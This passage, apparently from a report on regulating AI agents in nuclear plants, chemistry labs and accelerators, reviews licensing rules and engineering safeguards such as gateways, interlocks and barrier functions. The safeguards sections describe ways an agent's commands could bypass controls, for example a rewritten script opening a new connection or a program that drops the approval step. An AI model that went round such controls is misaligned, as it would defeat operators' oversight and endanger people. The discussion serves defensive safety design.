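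In the first of two steps in Sandia's evaluation, reviewers rated the application's performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability on a four-level scale to judge whether it was ready for a full review. For performance, level 1 means that nobody knows how well the system works. Level 2 requires a test on a broad benchmark, level 3 a test on the specific task, and level 4 a test with the system's intended users, together with good estimates of uncertainty. An agent tested only on a general benchmark such as LabSafety Bench would reach level 2 for performance.

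In the second step, the reviewers examined how the AI would affect the safety of the whole system. Many of their questions concerned daily use, such as how to set the threshold for reporting a fault, how to decide that a sensor had failed, and how to tell when the software needed recalibrating. Vilim and colleagues conclude that developers should consider such questions during research, and that the accuracy a system needs should depend on its effect on safety. They also note that the best-performing model may not produce the safest system.

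The exercise gives applicants a realistic idea of an American review, but the software only diagnosed faults and did not control the sodium system. The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The final version was not on the August list in the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026), though the list does include a May letter on human factors in the autonomous operation of advanced reactors, which is closely tied to how many operators a plant needs.

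#### What the 2026 rule changes mean

Unlike the mock review, the NRC's new licensing rules are binding. They cover whole reactors, so their effect on AI has to be inferred. Part 53, an optional licensing route the NRC issued in March 2026, requires applicants to use a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience to show that safety features work. An applicant that relied on a learned model for a safety function would presumably need the same kinds of evidence for the model.

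In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule for commercial reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (previously the Department of Defense) has already authorised. An applicant may cite that authorisation to help show that a design performs its safety functions. The applicant must explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC requirements and address any change in the design or its functions, hazards, site or safety assumptions.

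The rule could matter for AI if one of these departments authorised a demonstration reactor with an AI controller, because a company could cite that authorisation when applying for a commercial licence. If the company had retrained the controller since the authorisation, it would probably have to treat the new version as a change. The July test at PUR-1 would not qualify on its own, because the NRC licenses that reactor.

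The October rule carries out part of a May 2025 executive order, which says that when another department has already reviewed a design, the NRC should look only at new risks and not revisit those the department has addressed. The quality of the first review would therefore be very important, because the NRC might not thoroughly examine an AI controller that the Energy Department had examined only briefly.

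A demonstration might also be too short to reveal rare failures. If a controller causes a dangerous failure once every ten years on average, a one-year demonstration would have about a 90% chance of showing none. The demonstration would be much stronger evidence for the reactor's physical design than for a learned model, because engineers can also analyse the design but can judge the model mainly by its behaviour.

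Other changes are still proposals. In May 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a licensing route for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks, which would include a similar provision for earlier authorisations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, July 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to change reactor licensing more widely. Applicants cannot rely on either proposal until the NRC makes it final.

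### British trials

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a proposed use of new technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency first tried this with two uses of AI in 2023. They found that an AI system's performance could change greatly when it was given new data, such as data with a different level of noise. They also warned that gradual changes, such as the ageing of a motor, could alter a system's behaviour until it defeated a safety measure, so operators would need to monitor the system.

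A second project ran with four nuclear companies from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR published the results in April. Both uses the project examined involve interpreting images.

#### Welds and waste

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI to inspect radiographs, images that show flaws inside the metal, of welds. One model would separate radiographs with defects from those without, and a second would identify which defects need action. A radiographer would review every radiograph that the software flags as needing action but only a sample of those it clears.

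The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. At that rate, the software could miss one defect in ten. Even if the radiographer rechecked a tenth of the cleared radiographs and never made a mistake, 9% of the defects would get through. The safety case would need to include other protection against a leaking weld. The companies had also trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the tests can measure how many defects the software misses but not how often it would reject a sound weld.

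The other use concerns radioactive waste at old nuclear sites run by Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services. One system would film drops of sludge, estimate from their shape how runny the sludge is, and advise an operator how far to fill a container. The operator would make the final decision. The initial target is to assess at least two in three drops correctly.

Another AI system would look for particular items among mixed waste. As ONR describes it, a conventional gamma detector would then check the radioactivity of the items the AI identified. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should find, while the existing manual process has sent no items to the wrong waste stream. A safety case would have to explain how the 20% or so that the AI misses would be caught.

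#### What ONR learned

The companies and regulators drafted parts of a mock safety case around three claims: the requirements for the system are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. These claims are manageable for a model that performs one task and stops learning before use. For example, when software marks a defect on a radiograph, a person can check it against the original. ONR considers a general-purpose generative model harder to check. When the model's requirements are incomplete, assessors have no clear standard for what counts as a failure.

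The third claim depends on controlling changes. ONR expects a company to have a way to decide which changes could affect safety, but not to repeat every test after every update. Using a model in a new setting also requires a fresh assessment, even if its task stays the same. A company could begin with strict controls, record how often the AI makes mistakes, and relax a control once the evidence shows it is unnecessary.

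Good training data may be hard to obtain. Nuclear welders make few serious mistakes, so developers have few real defects to train a model on. They may have to use artificial defects or images from other industries, and would need to show that these resemble real defects in nuclear welds.

A licensee that buys a model remains legally accountable for it and needs staff who understand both AI and the plant. A supplier may not want to disclose its training data or methods, so ONR advises companies to agree with suppliers early on access to evidence. Getting that access would be particularly difficult for a laboratory that relied on a general-purpose model from a large AI company.

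ONR found no fundamental reason that either proposal would be incompatible with existing regulation. It based this conclusion on limited information and stated that the report was not a formal regulatory position. A separate team would assess any real application. The finding is encouraging for similar image-analysis tools but gives little support for letting an AI agent adjust a reactor's power or open its valves.

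ONR intends to move gradually towards uses of AI with more autonomy and more serious consequences. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations of a taskforce on nuclear regulation, including one for a programme to increase the use of digital technologies such as AI.

### A route map for Britain

ONR commissioned Adelard to plan how British nuclear plants could adopt AI and what research that would require. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) is advice to the regulator, not official policy. It divides AI systems into four groups and recommends starting with the simpler and less critical ones.

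| Adelard's group | Example | What the safety case would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when parts need maintenance | The AI's failures cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Some safety risk, contained by other equipment | Limited control within hard limits | Limits and monitors prevent or catch dangerous failures |
| Some safety risk, hard to contain | An autonomous system that can fall back to a safe state | The consequences of an undetected failure are tolerable |
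| Safety-critical, with tight restrictions | None given | The benefits justify the risk, and the restrictions make the AI trustworthy enough |

An agent that controlled a process within limits enforced by conventional equipment would be in the second group. Adelard also puts in this group an AI system that triggers a reactor shutdown, if a conventional system or an operator backs it up. Such a system could add protection, but its false alarms would stop the plant, so even with a backup it needs some evidence of reliability.

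Adelard also considers whether anyone would notice a failure, a factor missing from the 2024 grid. It rates a failure with a minor effect on safety functions as low risk if conventional monitors can easily detect it and medium risk if they cannot. On the flow-chemistry rig, a monitor could easily reject an instruction to heat the tube to 400 °C. An instruction to heat it to 145 °C would be harder to catch, because that is a normal temperature but dangerous for the particular mixture in the tube.

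The plan has three overlapping phases. The first, lasting one to two years, is for research into gaps and methods. In the second, over one to five years, regulators would accept the first AI components for uses that require only modest reliability. In the third, over three to ten years, they would accept more critical systems, including AI in control rooms. Adelard judged in March 2026 that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase and recommended developing methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy.

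A companion report, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), explains why the more critical uses may take so long. It warns that without a full specification, it is hard to analyse hazards, and tests are limited in what they can show. If a model keeps learning while in use, the licensee must also show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Bought equipment is also likely to contain more code written by language models, so AI could affect a plant even if its owner never chose to use AI.

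ONR concludes from the commissioned research that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI where its failure would have significant consequences. But ONR now sees signs that, in some applications, a well-designed system around the AI could make an adequate safety case possible.

### International work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, issues standards and advice but does not license reactors. ONR describes the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* as a broad introduction to current uses, data and the management of AI systems over their lifetime. In April 2026, the IAEA was preparing another document, on safety and security.

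The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has run an international sandbox on AI that monitors power stations in real time. As in Britain, the participants wrote a mock safety case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They saw considerable value in the technology but found it hard to justify technically. They also concluded that where a failure would be more serious, an AI system's ability to explain its output would not be enough.

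France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, is working with the NRC and GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, on software that analyses written language. The NRC's part concerns reports of events at nuclear plants. The project should help regulators in their own work, but it does not address AI that controls a reactor. China did not take part in this project or in the 2024 principles, and a Chinese applicant would have to satisfy China's National Nuclear Safety Administration.

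### Has any regulator approved a learned model for a safety function?

None of the documents above records such an approval, for example for a model that decides when to shut down a reactor. In Britain, Adelard's assessment implies that by March 2026 regulators had not accepted AI even for uses that need only modest reliability. A month later, ONR wrote that there were few examples of AI operating at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. In the United States, the sodium application was an exercise, and PUR-1's digital licence covered conventional equipment.

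An applicant in Britain or the United States is unlikely to have a precedent to cite, although a little-noticed approval may exist elsewhere. The applicant would probably have to agree with the regulator on what evidence was needed before producing it. The task would be easier if the applicant used AI only for control and left every safety function to conventional equipment.

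## Who decides whether an agent may run a laboratory or an accelerator?

Outside licensed nuclear sites, the organisation that wants to use an AI agent usually decides for itself. In a university chemistry laboratory in Britain or America, no official has to approve the agent before it starts. An American chemical company with large quantities of dangerous material must analyse the hazards in detail, but it approves its own changes. At a US Department of Energy accelerator, the department approves the limits on operation, and the laboratory judges whether an agent would stay within them. European Union rules address machine learning directly but exclude much research equipment.

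The flow-chemistry rig, with an agent setting its temperature and flow, shows how much depends on the building it stands in.

### In a university laboratory

The main American rule is *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. It applies to work in containers that one person can handle easily and safely. The employer must write a Chemical Hygiene Plan, which sets out procedures and protective equipment, and appoint a qualified employee as Chemical Hygiene Officer. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, the plan must also identify any work that the employer considers hazardous enough to need approval in advance. A university could include agent-run experiments, but it would decide whether to do so and would grant any approval itself.

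The standard covers dangers to health, such as poisoning and corrosive burns. Its definition of a hazardous chemical excludes substances that are dangerous only because they burn or explode, although burning solvent may be the worst danger on this rig. Fire falls under other OSHA rules, including a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but these rules don't require a safety case for a small rig.

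The standard also does not apply to work that is part of a production process or simulates one. An agent that searches for the best conditions for manufacturing a drug might be doing such work, and OSHA's ordinary rules for each substance would then apply.

OSHA can inspect a laboratory and penalise the employer, but its rules protect only employees, not unpaid students. Federal OSHA also has no authority over state employers. Some states run approved schemes for public workers, but Texas does not, so neither federal nor state inspectors cover its public universities.

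In Britain, a university must assess the risks from substances hazardous to health under one set of regulations (COSHH) and the risks of fire and explosion under another (DSEAR). It must review an assessment when the work changes significantly. Handing the heater and pumps to an agent looks like such a change, but the university decides whether it is one. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace regulator, can inspect the laboratory and stop dangerous work, but it does not approve ordinary chemistry experiments beforehand.

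### In a chemical company

A company's small research laboratory comes under much the same rules as a university's. Stricter American rules apply when a process involves enough dangerous material. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets the threshold at 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) for chlorine and 100 pounds for phosgene, a very poisonous gas. For liquids that ignite easily, it is 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) in one location, with an exception for some storage tanks. Five litres of solvent weigh about 4 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the threshold for such liquids.

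The thresholds are the same regardless of who or what controls the process. The rule would apply to an experienced crew handling 10,000 pounds of hot solvent, but not to a company that put an untested agent in charge of 9,000 pounds.

Above the threshold, the company must write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, along with the consequences of going outside them. These limits already make up most of an operating envelope for an agent. A team must then analyse the hazards, including what would happen if the controls failed, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. The team must include someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis, but it isn't required to include anyone who understands AI.

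#### When the company changes something

Adding an agent would trigger the rule's "management of change" procedure. The company first checks whether the change is a "replacement in kind", meaning the new item meets the existing design specification. A new pump of the same type would qualify, but an agent that takes over decisions from an operator would not. The company must then consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up.

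A company must carry out a further safety review before start-up only if the modification is significant enough to change the written safety information. It might argue that an agent working within the old temperature and flow limits does not change that information, but this argument would be weak if the old hazard analysis assumed that an operator would notice a blockage.

Model updates raise a similar problem. If the design specification names a particular model version, a new version is clearly a change. But if it requires only "an agent that keeps the reactor within limits", the company could call almost any model a replacement in kind and skip the procedure. The specification should therefore name the model version and the settings that affect its behaviour.

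The operating procedures must assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so the company could not leave that job to the agent alone. But the rule doesn't require OSHA to approve the analysis or the change. The company audits its own compliance every three years, and the auditor may be an employee. Within 48 hours of an incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, the company must start investigating it. The reports stay with the company, so they don't make up for the lack of a public register of laboratory accidents.

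#### The British equivalent

Britain's major-accident regulations, known as COMAH, give outsiders a larger role but apply only at larger quantities. For chlorine, the lower tier begins at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. A lower-tier site needs a written policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must send a safety report to the Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulator, and a new site cannot start operating until they have examined it and given their conclusions. The operator must also revise the report before making any change that could significantly affect the danger of a major accident.

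A plant with 5 tonnes of chlorine would need a full process hazard analysis in America. In Britain it would fall below the COMAH threshold, though the ordinary duties to assess and reduce risk would still apply. A British plant with 30 tonnes would need an outside examination that the American safety rule does not require.

### At an Energy Department accelerator

The Department of Energy owns a network of national laboratories, most of which contractors run. Its current accelerator order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), took effect in August. A laboratory needs four things before it operates an accelerator under the order:

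- a safety assessment document, which describes the facility, analyses its hazards and explains the controls
- an accelerator safety envelope, which sets the limits and essential safeguards for operation
- a process for reviewing new safety issues
- a readiness review of the equipment, staff and procedures

The department must approve the safety envelope, normally through its local manager. A senior official must approve it instead if a credible accident could, even with safeguards working, expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation or to toxic chemicals above a set level. Under the order, these four requirements do not apply to simple machines whose effects stay within the local work area, or to accelerators of up to 10 million electronvolts. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, where the Osprey agent works, runs at nearly 200 times that energy.

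#### Does an agent need fresh approval?

The order calls a possible gap in the existing analysis an "unreviewed safety issue". Suppose scientists move the flow-chemistry rig to an X-ray beamline to watch the reaction as it happens. The laboratory would work through these steps:

1. Decide whether the proposal is an activity that the process covers. Modifications, temporary changes and new activities all count, so adding an agent almost certainly does.
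2. Separate the hazards that are specific to the accelerator from those that other safety programmes manage. A solvent fire is an ordinary laboratory hazard, but the laboratory must still ask whether it could cause an accelerator hazard, for example by damaging the wiring of a radiation interlock.
3. Check whether the safety assessment and the approved envelope adequately deal with each accelerator hazard.
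4. Check whether the activity would exceed any limit in the envelope.
5. Ask the department for approval if the envelope does not adequately cover a hazard or if the activity would exceed a limit. Otherwise, the laboratory may go ahead on its own authority.

The rig would probably pass without a new approval if the shielding and interlocks protected people whatever the agent did. An agent that adjusted the accelerator's magnets might also pass if it used the same channels as the operators and stayed within the same ranges. A harder case would be an agent that controlled cooling water for a beam dump, the block that absorbs an unwanted beam. If the dump overheated, it could release radioactive material, and the safety assessment might depend on an operator watching the water flow.

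A laboratory would also need the department's approval to have an agent replace an operator required by its safety envelope, even if the agent used the same controls. Jefferson Lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025), for example, has separate sections on operator staffing for different beam destinations.

If the agent has already started when the laboratory finds a hazard that was not adequately covered, the laboratory must suspend the affected work at once and make the equipment safe. The department must then approve the activity.

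The weak point is that the laboratory itself judges whether the envelope is adequate. The new 2026 order also seems to give the department less control over how laboratories make that judgement. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Unreviewed Safety Issue Process* follows the previous order, from 2022, and the laboratory's rules based on that order require the department to approve the review process. Under the 2026 order, laboratories only have to notify the department when they revise the process. Older terms stay in force wherever they are part of a laboratory's contract, so practice may differ between sites for some time.

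In *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, Le Houx (2026) proposes a stricter approach for large shared facilities, using a scale from manual operation at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 4, an agent manages a whole series of experiments while a person can veto major changes. Le Houx wants a rigorous safety case before any facility allows this. He argues that if such an agent drove a motor past its safe limit, liability would extend beyond the operator to the process that had certified the agent. He considers level 5 an unacceptable risk at national facilities with many users. The department's order has no such scale and would treat a level 4 agent like any other change.

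#### The department's nuclear facilities

A different rule, Part 830 of the federal energy regulations, covers buildings where the department's contractors handle significant amounts of nuclear material. The contractor writes a documented safety analysis, which identifies possible accidents and the controls that prevent or limit them, and the department approves it. This analysis is much closer to a nuclear safety case than anything a university must write.

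The test for changes is also more sensitive. The contractor asks whether a change could make an accident in the analysis more likely or more serious, make a new kind of accident possible, or reduce a margin of safety. If so, the department must approve the change first. An agent that caused an interlock to trip more often could make an accident more likely, and so need approval, without breaching any operating limit.

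### European rules for machines and AI

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the design of machines, including many that users build for themselves, so a university that assembled its own robotic rig could have a manufacturer's duties. But the regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. This exclusion probably covers a rig that students build for one project, but probably not a standard industrial robot arm that stays in the laboratory for years. The regulation also excludes machinery for a nuclear installation if complying could undermine nuclear safety.

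A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that always need assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A learned model that decided when to cut off the heater could fall within this category, but an agent that only chose the rig's temperature and flow would not. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model counts if its developer trained it once and then froze it.

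The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) shows that in April experts were still drafting the guide to the regulation, including its part on AI. The guide will not be binding.

Under the regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine already in use generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. A physical or digital change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Adding an agent could make a burst tube more likely and still not be a substantial modification, if the existing guards were enough to deal with the extra risk.

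#### The AI Act after the postponement

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Developers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

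Most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. For about 18 months before then, outside assessors may have to judge learned safety components without these requirements.

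The July amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. It excludes AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that seeks a better yield seems to be excluded, but it would look much more like a safety component if nothing else could stop it from overheating the tube. An independent cut-out would therefore protect people and help the developer argue that the agent is not a safety component. Even if AI in a machine is a safety component, it is high-risk only if the machine or component also needs an outside safety assessment.

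The AI Act exempts systems that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a chemistry department built for its own experiments should qualify. A general-purpose assistant that the department bought would not become exempt just because chemists used it. The Act also exempts research and testing on AI products before they reach the market, but this second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Neither exemption removes an employer's ordinary duty to protect its workers.

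### One agent in three places

The table assumes that the agent controls temperature and flow but has no part in the protection system. The chemical company's rows cover a full-scale process because its small laboratories resemble a university's.

| Where the agent works | Main written evidence | Who reviews the agent | Outside approval before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory, US | Chemical Hygiene Plan | University | None |
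| University laboratory, Britain | Risk assessments for health, fire and explosion | University | None |
| Chemical company above the threshold, US | Safe limits, hazard analysis and record of the change | Company | None under the process-safety rule |
| Upper-tier chemical site, Britain | Safety report, revised if the agent could significantly affect major-accident risk | Company, with regulators examining the report | Required for a new site; a change may bring further examination |
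| Energy Department accelerator, agent within the approved envelope | Safety assessment, envelope and record of the safety-issue review | Laboratory | None for the agent itself |
| Energy Department accelerator, agent outside the envelope | The same documents, with the new hazard or limit analysed | Laboratory, then the department | Required |

Universities have the least outside scrutiny, possibly in the EU as well, where a temporary research rig with an agent built solely for research could fall outside both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The researcher who wants the results may then be the only person to assess the agent, unless the university's own rules require an independent review. American universities can simply require one by adding agent-run experiments to the work that needs prior approval under the Chemical Hygiene Plan. The reviewer would need the authority to refuse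 approval and enough knowledge of both the chemistry and the agent to judge when to refuse.

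## Can limits outside the agent carry the safety argument?

Nobody can yet show how reliably an AI agent behaves, so most designers of agent-run equipment assume that the agent will sometimes send a dangerous command and rely on separate software, circuits and valves to stop it. These safeguards can carry the main safety argument for a hazard if a sensor detects the danger early enough for equipment to stop it, the agent cannot interfere with that equipment, and the agent does not trigger it too often. Many laboratory hazards fail at least one of these conditions.

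### One command through the layers

Staff at the Advanced Photon Source, where agents already operate some X-ray instruments, recommend placing limits outside the agent. Their paper, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), advises facilities to treat an agent as a fallible operator, not as a safety controller. A prompt cannot enforce a limit, so each request should pass through controls that work the same way whatever the model does. These controls should block any request outside the operating envelope before it reaches the equipment.

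Suppose the flow-chemistry rig, which pumps flammable solvent through a heated tube, has an operating envelope that ends at 150 °C, and the agent requests 180 °C. The table traces this request through each layer, and the last column gives an example of how the danger could get past that layer.

| Layer | What it does | How the danger could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tool | Lets the agent request an experiment with a temperature, flow rate and duration, but not switch the heater directly | The request is a valid use of the tool |
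| Range check | Refuses any temperature above 150 °C | An engineer typed the limit as 1500 |
| Control-system limit | Accepts no heater setting above 155 °C | The heater's relay sticks on, so heating continues whatever the setting |
| Hardware interlock | Cuts the heater's power at 170 °C, using its own sensor and relay | The sensor has come loose from the tube |
| Safe shutdown | Flushes the tube with cool solvent | The tube is blocked |

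The first three layers are usually software and may run on the same computer, so one fault could disable all three. The safety case should therefore rest mainly on the interlock.

The safe state depends on the process. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose protection system closes the inlet and outlet valves when the temperature gets too high. On the flow-chemistry rig, the same response would trap hot, reacting liquid in the tube. The rig should instead cut the heater and keep pumping cool solvent. If a blockage stops the flow, the remaining protection would be a relief valve that opens under pressure, without power or a signal.

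Small laboratories built equipment with built-in safety limits before language models could run experiments. *A simple, space constrained NIRIM type reactor for chemical vapour deposition* (2018) describes a reactor that grows diamond from hot gas and can run unattended for long periods. Software prevents the user from selecting mixtures of hydrogen and oxygen that could burn. A hardwired switch shuts off the gas if the pressure exceeds 70 torr, about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. Another switch cuts the microwave power if the cooling water falls below 6 litres a minute. An agent could take over the choice of gas flows without affecting either switch.

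### Safeguards at the Advanced Photon Source

The equipment at the Advanced Photon Source runs on EPICS, control software that many accelerators use. Du and colleagues suggest placing a gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS. The gateway would let the agent read a named set of channels and change only those that its task requires. If the agent rewrote its own code, or ran a script that opened a new connection, it would still have to go through the gateway. The gateway could also log the agent's commands and limit how quickly it sends them.

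Two legitimate users can still cause trouble by commanding the same instrument at once. Du and colleagues recommend a lock that applies to agents, people and scripts, so that only the current holder can move anything. The lock should expire if its holder crashes, and an operator should be able to revoke it.

Some of the facility's beamlines have a partial version of this. A tool called BAIT MCP passes an agent's commands to a server that runs one operation at a time. During an experiment, the agent can read a motor's position, but the server rejects its commands to move the motor. Du and colleagues point out that the server cannot detect commands that bypass it, such as those from an operator moving a motor by hand. BAIT MCP also leaves any request for human approval to the program that runs the agent. If a laboratory switched to a program without an approval step, the same tool would move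 equipment without review.

The accelerator is harder to divide up than the beamlines because one control system with a few million channels serves the whole machine. The Osprey agent framework, which the Advanced Photon Source also uses, mostly has read-only access there. Where it can make changes, software checks each one against a list of approved channels and a limit for each channel. In one application, the agent chooses the settings for an existing routine that measures the electron beam. Osprey does not yet settle conflicts between agents over the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues say this has caused no practical problem while access remains so restricted, but they expect to need a solution as agents gain autonomy.

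These recommendations deserve some weight because they come from people who run agents on real instruments. But Du and colleagues do not report how often the safeguards fail, so an applicant who copied the design would still have to produce evidence of their failure rate.

### PUDA's driver boundary

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at the driver, the program that translates commands into signals for a particular device. Engineers write and review the driver, which gives the agent a catalogue of simple commands, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. Before a command reaches the device, PUDA checks that the command exists and has the required inputs, and that each value has the right type and falls within the allowed range.

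The agent cannot rewrite the driver during an experiment. Between experiments, a coding agent may help improve the driver, but the new version enters the catalogue only after review, validation and a restart of the device's software.

Limiting the commands an agent can send makes an assessor's job more manageable. If a flow-chemistry rig accepts 12 commands, an engineer can work out what each one does at both ends of its range, but couldn't do the same for every program an agent might write. Sequences are still a problem, because 12 commands can form 248,832 sequences of five, even before counting the values each command can take.

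Ren and colleagues do not claim that PUDA makes every command safe or certifies the chemistry, and leave those tasks to range checks in the drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures and people. Several laboratories have used PUDA to handle samples, make materials and measure devices, but the paper does not report how many dangerous commands PUDA stopped.

Other designs have the same limitation. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that coats mirrors with thin layers of material. Its commands go through the same interlocks as those from the operators' panels. These interlocks protect the machine but contain no model of the coating process. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for equipment that traps charged atoms. The system can cap the radio-frequency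 power, but it does not check whether an experiment makes sense. Such safeguards may be enough where the main danger is damage to the instrument. On a chemical rig, much of the danger comes from the material inside, which can react violently while every device stays within its limits.

### Operating domains and barrier functions

*Safe-SDL* tries to set limits on the process as well as the machine. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. For a laboratory, the domain is a mathematical version of the operating envelope, covering temperatures, pressures, positions, materials and how far the procedure has progressed. One constraint might be that the liquid stays at or below 150 °C, and another that the heater is on only when liquid is flowing. The laboratory is inside the domain when it meets every constraint.

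Checking only the present state is not enough. Liquid at 149 °C is within a 150 °C limit, but if it is warming by 10 °C a minute, it will cross the limit in six seconds. A control barrier function also restricts how fast the process may approach the limit.

The function h(x) measures the remaining margin, where x is the state of the equipment. The safe set contains all the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the temperature limit, h = 150 − T, where T is the liquid's temperature, so the margin is 10 at 140 °C and zero at 150 °C. The controller must satisfy this condition:

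dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate that depends on how much of it is left. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. A simple choice is a tenth of the margin per minute. The condition then becomes:

dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (150 − T)

The rule lets the liquid warm by up to 5 °C a minute at 100 °C and up to 1 °C a minute at 140 °C, but not at all at 150 °C. If the liquid starts at 100 °C and warms as fast as the rule allows, it reaches about 132 °C after 10 minutes and 147.5 °C after 30, but never reaches 150 °C.

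Software can use this condition to correct the agent's commands. For example, it leaves a command for 3 °C a minute unchanged at 100 °C, but reduces it to 1 °C a minute at 140 °C. The software in *Safe-SDL* searches for the smallest change that satisfies every constraint, so that the agent can otherwise continue its experiment.

The mathematical guarantee depends on the equipment being powerful enough to enforce the limit. Suppose that at 140 °C the reaction alone warms the liquid by 2 °C a minute, even with the heater off and the cooling at full power. No command can meet the 1 °C limit at that point, so the software would have had to act earlier.

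Delays cause another problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on this kind of software, explains that the basic condition cannot be enforced when the control has no direct effect on how fast the limited quantity changes. In its example, an object has a limit on its position, and a force changes the object's acceleration at once but its speed only over time. Similarly, if a heater warms a liquid through a metal block, the liquid keeps heating for a while after the power goes off. More advanced barrier functions can handle such delays, but only with a good model of the delays.

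A barrier function also needs an accurate temperature reading. It is therefore most useful for keeping the process away from the limit, backed by a separate interlock that needs no model and cuts the power at 170 °C.

*Safe-SDL* adds a procedure for checking a whole action in advance. The system records the request, locks the equipment, takes sensor readings, simulates the action and tests the result against the limits. If the action passes, the system carries it out, monitors it and confirms the final state. In the paper's example, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, so the system rejects the plan, and the agent revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

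The paper presents this as a documented case but gives no measurements from it and leaves deployment results to a later version. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which builds on this work, is still a design and an evaluation plan. It acknowledges that complete sensor failures, unknown reactions and hazards outside the model require a safe shutdown, so a protection system is still necessary.

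### What researchers have tested

*APEXA* (2026) reports a test of fixed checks on motor commands at an X-ray facility. The checks cover limit switches, position, speed, the length of continuous movements and any move of more than half the motor's range. The checks did not fail in any of 200 trials, whichever of four language models sent the commands. This is good evidence that the code works the same way for different models. But the trials used a simulated controller, so they could not reveal a broken limit switch or a motor that kept moving after a stop command.

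*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) reports a series of experiments on real equipment in which software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests, or 2.6%. Three were repeats of an identical request, which could have become an endless loop, and three would have queued a sample twice. Others involved conflicting claims on the instrument or a full queue. None of the 12 would obviously have hurt anyone. Checks in the agent's own process stopped nine of them, and the service on the instrument's computer stopped only three. A different program that connected directly to that service would have bypassed the checks in the agent's process.

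Whether a command is safe may depend on what has already happened, such as how much liquid has been added to a vessel. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that tracks the state of the laboratory and simulates each block of commands before running it. The simulator rejected an attempt to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. In another experiment, commands that had to pass the same check pressed some tips against the bottom of their wells, partly blocking the tips, and a person found the cause by watching a video. The experiments used only dyed water, so they did not test the system's rules against mixing dangerous chemicals.

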